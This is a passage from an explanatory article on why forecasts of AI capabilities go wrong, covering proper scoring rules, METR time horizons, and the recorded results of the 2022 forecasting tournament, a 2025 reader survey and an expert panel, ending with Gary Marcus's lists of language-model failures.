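# Why predictions of AI capabilities go wrong: the errors of skeptics, optimists and forecasters

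## How a prediction about AI is recorded and scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Computer scientists have published such predictions since the 1950s, and economists, company executives and professional forecasters have since joined them. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so the predictions can be compared with events. Some abilities arrived decades later than the field's founders expected, while others arrived within a few years, much sooner than most specialists had predicted. Governments prepare too late when they expect too little of AI, and spend money on problems that do not arise when they expect too much.

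Comparing a prediction with what happened takes some care. A remark in an interview often gives no date, a single unlikely event can make a sound forecast look wrong, and people remember spectacular mistakes better than dull successes. Weather forecasters faced these problems long before anyone forecast AI. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that atmospheric scientists developed much of the method for checking forecasts. The method can also be applied to AI, with some complications.

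### What a capability forecast contains

A capability forecast predicts whether an AI system will be able to do a specific task by a specific date. Scoring one requires the task, the threshold that counts as success, the date and the probability. It also requires a resolution, which is a decision about whether the forecast came true, based on rules fixed beforehand.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that asks for forecasts about AI in terms of probabilities. One question asks how likely AI is, by given dates, to solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040. Another question asks for the highest score that any AI model will reach on FrontierMath, a set of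 very hard mathematics problems. Panelists name a score for each of several probabilities. The median expert's middle estimate for 2030 was 75%, meaning an even chance that the best score will be at least that high.

Public statements rarely have all four parts. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI. This prediction has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong, and "maybe" could mean 5% or 60%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "whole classes of jobs going away" without giving a date or a number of jobs. Such remarks may turn out to be true, but nobody can score them as hits or misses.

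Without fixed rules, two people who disagreed beforehand can both claim afterwards to have been right. Writing good rules is hard even for specialists. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents misread it.

### Who makes the forecasts

A skeptic is someone who has predicted, on record, slower AI progress than most forecasters of the time, and an optimist is someone who has predicted faster progress. Both terms are neutral. A domain expert is a forecaster chosen for knowledge of the subject, which here mostly means AI research. A superforecaster is one chosen for proven accuracy on many earlier questions, usually about politics and economics. Domain experts and superforecasters can also be skeptics or optimists.

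Murphy and colleagues apply the last two labels in the panel they run. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. Most of its 60 superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence services. That tournament dealt with geopolitics, so a superforecaster's record shows skill with probabilities but not how far that skill extends to AI.

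### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasters most often measure AI capabilities with a benchmark, such as FrontierMath, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Murphy and colleagues set that point at 90% for FrontierMath. Saturation makes it difficult to compare systems released years apart, because a system from 2019 and one from 2025 seldom have a useful test in common.

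METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure that covers a wider range. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified notation the curve is

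P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. Take an invented system with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. Its chance of success is 80% on a task of 24 minutes and 20% on a task of ten hours. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about this size in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

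METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. At a 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than staff who know it. The figure also applies to only one kind of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

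The measurements are also rough. The later version of the suite has only about 230 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, according to a March note by METR (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

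By May 2026 the strongest models were too capable for the suite, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, a twofold measurement error equals less than four months of progress, so a forecast that seems to miss a date by a month or two may have been correct.

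### Two scoring rules

Once a forecast has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common rule in 1950. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting traces to work by Good in 1952, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

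Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower score is better under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a certain examination by the end of the year. Ada says 5%, Ben says 25%, and the system passes. Ada's Brier score is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and Ben's is (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56. Their logarithmic scores are 3.00 and 1.39. Ben does better under both rules, although he also thought the event unlikely. The penalties under the two rules differ more when a forecaster is wrong and even more confident than Ada.

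| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, having forecast it at 5% instead of 25% adds 0.34 to the Brier score, where higher is worse. Forecasting 1% instead of 5% adds only 0.08, because the score cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic score rises by 1.61 in both cases, since each step divides the probability by five. The Brier score therefore penalizes "very unlikely" and "impossible" almost equally, whereas calling just one event "impossible" makes a forecaster's average logarithmic score infinite if that event happens. The logarithmic score suits questions where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, and the Brier score is more practical for records in which people have rounded small chances down to zero.

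Both rules are strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery define to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her real belief. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The last term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she does best to state *q*. If Ben believed 25% but said 5% to sound decisive, he would worsen his expected score from 0.19 to 0.23. The plain, unsquared gap lacks this property, because a forecaster who believed 25% would get the best expected score by saying 0%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues tie part of their panelists' pay to proper scoring rules.

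Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery warn that an average score reflects both the forecaster's skill and how easy the situations were to predict. For example, forecasters will score very well without knowing much if they forecast only whether next year's best model will beat this year's.

Scores also combine two qualities, calibration and sharpness. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes-or-no questions means how close they are to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of ten questions, three of which resolve yes, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped distinguish those three from the other seven. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as maximizing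 sharpness while staying calibrated.

### Error and bad luck

Ada's poor score does not show that she made a mistake, because events with a real probability of 5% happen one time in twenty. But the pass is evidence for Ben's forecast over hers, since it was five times as likely on his view. A reader who had thought Ada ten times as likely as Ben to have the right probability should now think her only twice as likely.

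Telling an error from bad luck takes a set of forecasts. Suppose Ada gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events. If 5% were right, about one should happen, and four or more would happen less than 2% of the time, so four would be good evidence that her 5% was too low.

That argument depends largely on the outcomes being unrelated, and AI outcomes seldom are. The same growth in computing power and the same research methods improve many abilities at once. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. Asking whether one company's model will pass a test is therefore nearly the same as asking whether its rival's will. METR has also found similar exponential trends in several domains, though at different levels.

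An invented example shows why it matters whether predictions are independent. Ada gives a 5% chance to each of four AI achievements, and all four happen. If they were independent, the chance of that was 1 in 160,000, and her method would look hopeless. But suppose she saw a 10% chance of unusually fast progress, in which case each achievement had a 41% chance, and otherwise gave each a 1% chance. Each achievement still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all four is about 1 in 350. If the achievements always came together or not at all, it would be 1 in 20. The four surprises mostly test a single judgment, how fast the whole field would move, so they still count against her, but much less than four independent failures would.

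Forecasters' answers to different questions are also correlated. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A person's answers to several questions may therefore rest on one general outlook, and if that outlook is wrong, the answers can all be wrong.

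### Selection and hindsight

People collect memorable misses, which can make good forecasters look bad. If perfectly calibrated people give a 5% chance to each of a thousand events, about fifty of the events will happen. A writer who leaves out the other 950 forecasts can publish a long and accurate list of experts who called something unlikely shortly before it occurred. An admirer can create the opposite impression by quoting only the hits, which is one source of disputes over self-graded records. Counting every forecast that a person or panel made over a period avoids both problems.

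Selection also affects who forecasts. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues assembled, 14% of the experts invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to match the invitations barely changed the results, which suggests that these two imbalances had little effect, though differences in traits that nobody recorded could still have skewed the results.

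Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was. Readers of the time-horizon chart are prone to it. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The points between them lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the rise now looks obvious. But Kwa and colleagues drew that line in 2025, and forecasters in 2019 did not have it. Judging a forecast fairly means using only the information available on the day it was made. This is much easier when forecasters write down their reasons along with their numbers, as Murphy and colleagues' panelists do.

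### The steps of a forecast

A score measures only how far off a forecast was. Finding out why it was off requires examining the steps that produced it. Suppose someone wants to know whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will prepare a small company's yearly accounts without needing an accountant's corrections. A forecaster takes six steps to reach a probability, but may not notice some of them.

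1. **Reading present failures.** The forecaster looks at what current systems get wrong in bookkeeping and judges whether those failures will last.
2. **Choosing a comparison.** She picks a reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as comparable. It might be the progress of AI at programming, or the slow spread of earlier accounting software.
3. **Estimating a rate.** She decides how fast systems are improving, often by trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured past rate of change.
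4. **Reading a benchmark.** She works out what a score on an accounting test reveals about ability, and how much room for improvement the test has left.
5. **Moving from test results to real work.** She allows for missing receipts, unusual contracts and the cost of an undetected mistake, none of which the test may contain.
6. **Wording the claim.** She fixes what "without needing corrections" means, who will check it, and what probability to state.

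## What forecasting panels predicted and what happened

A forecaster can go wrong at any of these six steps, and few people make enough forecasts about AI to show a pattern. Groups provide better evidence because many people answer the same questions on the same dates and the organizers keep every answer. Three groups have recorded detailed forecasts of AI: participants in a 2022 tournament, respondents to a survey about the year 2025, and members of a panel that began in mid-2025. They differed a good deal in background and in how fast they expected AI to improve.

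### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. They estimated the probabilities of events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some within a few years and others as late as 2100. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

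By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for four that measured AI capabilities. For three, participants predicted the best score AI would reach on a benchmark: MATH (problems from high-school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). For the fourth, they predicted the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

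The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome, and the logarithmic score for that probability. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
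| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions despite their record in other fields.

The Olympiad forecasts can be scored as yes-or-no predictions. The superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the superforecasters score 3.77, the experts 2.45, and a 50% forecast 0.69. The logarithmic rule separates the two groups more clearly because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability.

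The experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but the outcomes were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them. If they had always moved together, the odds would be only about 3 to 1, so the real strength of the evidence is somewhere between those figures.

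### A probability on one range of scores

The three benchmark figures are easy to misread because each is the probability given to one of several score ranges. If a forecaster gives 20% to an event that either happens or doesn't, she thinks it probably won't happen. But a forecaster who divides the scale from 0 to 100% into five equal ranges, and has no idea which is right, also gives 20% to each. The experts gave 43.5% to the range that contained the actual QuALITY score, and that may well have been the range they thought most likely.

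The logarithmic score also ignores how far the rest of the forecast was from the correct range. Suppose the best score lands in the top fifth of the scale. Ada gave that range 20% and the range just below it 80%. Ben also gave the top range 20%, but he put his other 80% on the lowest range. Both get a logarithmic score of 1.61, although Ada's forecast was much closer.

One remedy is to split the forecast into yes-or-no questions about whether the score will pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Ada gives probabilities of 100%, 100%, 100% and 20%, and her four Brier scores add up to 0.64. Ben gives 20% each time and gets 2.56, which is four times as bad. Gneiting and Raftery discuss scoring rules of this kind, which penalize forecasts for putting probability far from the outcome as well as for giving the outcome itself a low probability.

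The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models scored significantly higher on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY than tournament participants had anticipated. These forecasts were too low, but they can't be read as three more predictions that something would not happen. The Olympiad result is the clearest evidence that both groups had expected too little.

### What the tournament results can support

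The experts had an advantage on AI, but they were not better forecasters overall. Across the 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from chance. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

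Forecasters' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks such as human extinction. The superforecasters' misses on AI are therefore weak evidence about whether they also underestimated its dangers.

A question due in 2030 will test the same difference between the groups. Participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI has several definitions, most of which require AI to match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts gave 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, their logarithmic scores will be 4.61 and 2.41, so the superforecasters will do worse by 2.20. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, and the superforecasters will do better by 0.08. A forecast of 1% has a better expected score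 than one of 9% only if the true probability is below about 3.7%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later analyzed the answers of 421 people. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so the sample was self-selected. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

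Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The term meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters also saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Respondents predicted the best score at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model just as the survey began, so the starting scores below include o3's results where available. The last column gives a pace ratio, the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. Here it equals the actual gain over the year divided by the predicted gain, so a value below 1 means progress was slower than predicted.

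| Benchmark | Type of task | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
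| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches a level set by human experts. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld, and much too low on Cybench, where many respondents had not extended the existing trend. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because some respondents expected scores to reach the ceiling quickly.

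Some of these results are less exact than they look. RE-Bench has seven problems, but the final score covers only five and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents saw a starting score of 55%, because AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Measured from 55%, the pace ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

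The accurate median on FrontierMath may also be partly luck, because the overall figure of 40% combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement moved the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

### Were the respondents calibrated?

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of the 684 valid intervals for the five benchmarks contained it. The share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench.

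The 684 intervals appear almost perfectly calibrated, but they concern only five results, so a slightly higher score on one benchmark could have turned dozens of hits into misses. The figures also leave out more than half of the respondents, who gave no valid interval. Still, they show that the group was not wildly overconfident about benchmarks. But for the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% of the intervals contained the result, which was almost twice the median forecast.

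### Short timelines and long timelines

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups had forecast the year about equally well. On the five benchmarks, the earlier group had a mean score of −0.014 and the later group had one of 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

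This is surprising if the disagreement about timelines is mainly about how fast benchmark scores will rise. People who expected early machine intelligence did tend to predict higher scores, but people who agree about the scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that machines will take decades to reach human level. One important disagreement between them is how closely benchmark scores track progress toward machines that can do all human work, and another year of benchmark results would do little to settle it.

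The survey's broader questions gave mixed results. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models on a scale from low to critical, and respondents estimated the probability that each of three ratings would rise during the year. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

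Most of that penalty comes from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that models would find truly new ways to cause harm, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training, and OpenAI raised its rating on that ground. The outcome depended on OpenAI's own assessment as well as its models' abilities. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

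### The panel's forecasts of programming ability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues describe, recruits its members more systematically. In November and December 2025, its members forecast the best accuracy AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed but before the end of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% expected for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

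But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. Luck may therefore have made the forecast error larger. The question still resolves the same way, because the panelists had forecast the highest score that any model would record.

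### The time horizon at the end of 2026

In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's measure by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On May 8, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December. Measured in doublings, the horizon had covered 89% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

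The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. ErnestScribbler calculated that horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the human times also account for failed attempts. That adjustment would raise the Mythos figure to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, above every group's median forecast.

Later models have been more capable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with those tasks, but judged the advance to be roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers.

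Faisal's account of the November results describes tasks of about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is now roughly 7 to 10 hours, two to three times what the panel predicted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of 26.7 hours for September, converted from scores on a broader index of AI capability. Naam presents the figure as an example of how badly such conversions overstate what AI can do in real work. Both estimates still suggest that the panel's forecast was too low for the kind of task METR measures.

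The official resolution could be lower than either estimate, because it depends on which models METR measures and when. METR warns readers not to treat its list of horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. The horizons also give little information about how well models do work that a computer can't check. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

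The panel's forecasts for later years imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, while going from there to eight hours in 2030 requires one only about every 30 to 40 months. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, but it is hard to see why progress would slow so much at the end of 2026. If the 80% horizon is now between 7 and 10 hours, AI has already reached the level that the median expert expected around 2030, or is very close to it.

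Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did very well in 2025, coming third among the AI Digest respondents, but her forecast for 2026 erred in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the forecast she made on January 14, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She predicted 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. A horizon of one working week would still be within her range, near the top, so the range was more accurate than the median.

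### Revised views of AI's impact

In the same survey, panelists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, as they had first done in mid-2025. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

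Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. Of the individual respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

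A single upward revision may reflect surprising news, so it does not prove that the earlier forecast was a mistake. Forecasters who use all the information they have can't predict which way their next revision will go, because if they expected to raise an estimate later, they would raise it now. If the panel's estimates keep rising survey after survey, that will be evidence that its members react too slowly.

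### Forecasts of AGI

The panel's best-known figures are its median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

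The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it would, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, so readers who take 2050 as the year when experts think AGI becomes more likely than not are about seven years early.

The AI Digest respondents gave a median date of 2030 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is 20 years earlier than the panel's date, even though the standard is harder, so the difference must come mostly from who answered. Neither group's record on one-year questions can show which date is closer, because people with short and long timelines predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well.

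### The direction of the errors

In nearly every clear miss on AI capabilities, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. The exception is SWE-bench Verified. The misses were largest in the 2022 tournament, whose participants forecast further ahead than the later groups and did so before ChatGPT was released. The longer horizon can't fully explain the misses, because the panel's experts also missed badly on LiveCodeBench Pro when forecasting for the following year.

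The AI Digest respondents made the most accurate forecasts of benchmark results, and they had also expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Progress that year was fast, which favored their outlook, but in a slow year it would have made their forecasts too high. All these results come from 2022 to 2026, so they may reflect one long period of rapid improvement more than a permanent bias among forecasters.

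In 2022, superforecasters expected much less of AI than experts did. By the spring of 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than experts did, based on median forecasts for the year-end time horizon, eight-hour tasks and AGI.

| Forecasters | Question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Three language benchmarks and Olympiad gold | Too slow, by a wide margin |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Three language benchmarks and Olympiad gold | Too slow, by less |
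| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath | Almost exact |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Cybench and OSWorld | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Higher danger rating for help with weapons | Too low a probability |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | AI company revenue | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Public concern about technology | Too high |
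| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Too slow |
| Panel experts and superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Too slow, on the evidence so far |
| Panel experts and superforecasters, spring 2026 | Date of AGI | Unresolved |

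## Treating a present failure as a lasting limit

Most of the missed capability forecasts in the table above were too low. People often make such forecasts after seeing an AI system fail a test. They blame the failure on the system's method and conclude that later systems of the same kind will fail too.

Suppose the forecaster who is asking about company accounts sees a chatbot record a bank loan as income. She reasons that a program trained to predict the next word doesn't understand what a loan is, and that no such program will ever keep accounts, however large it becomes. The chatbot did make a mistake, and she may be right about the cause. But she is also assuming that no change developers make before 2028 will remove that cause.

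### What the inference requires

One failed test is weak evidence even about today's AI. The tester may have used an old model, worded the question badly, or asked only once. If a system solves a type of problem 30% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which answer is correct, for example by using a computer to check a formal proof.

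The choice of system also matters. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* on the second round of First Proof, a trial in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems. Four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the problems, but someone who had tried only one system might have counted fewer.

A forecaster who blames a failure on the method itself needs a reason that will still apply after developers add data and computing power, change the training, improve the instructions and connect the model to other software. Mathematics supplies a few such reasons. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) mentions a 1970 result that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. That limit applies to larger models too, because they are also algorithms.

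Most reasons for expecting a failure to last are weaker. Language models long struggled to count the letters in a word because they receive text in chunks, called tokens, rather than as separate letters. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that republishes threads from the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant compared this to people's inability to see ultraviolet light, and added that models now write code to do the counting. Models still receive text as tokens, but this no longer prevents them from giving the right answer.

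A single failure should change a forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a method can never do a certain task. Today's system is certain to fail if the method can't do the task, but even if the method can, the system might have, say, an 80% chance of failing because it is an early one. After seeing it fail, the forecaster should raise her estimate from 20% to only about 24%.

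Now suppose she sees no improvement over three new generations of models. This is much stronger evidence of a lasting limit than a single failure. If a method without such a limit has a 30% chance of not improving each time, she should raise her probability of a lasting limit from 20% to about 90%.

### Marcus's failure lists

Since January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic, has published examples of language models failing. That month he listed easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and called the model "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches." He reasoned that GPT-2 was an experiment in the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and that even huge amounts of data and computing power had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge.

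GPT-3, a model about 100 times larger, got most of those questions right. Marcus published 15 new problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 then solved most of them.

Early in 2025 Marcus found more mistakes by asking ChatGPT for tables, such as one of every US state with its population and income. He used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI was already selling access to o1, which had extra training in working through a problem before answering, for $20 a month. GPT-4o left out some states, while o1 listed all 50 and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had found. His test was accurate for the free version, but he used it to argue that hopes for AGI were a mass delusion, and to support that argument he needed to test the best model available.

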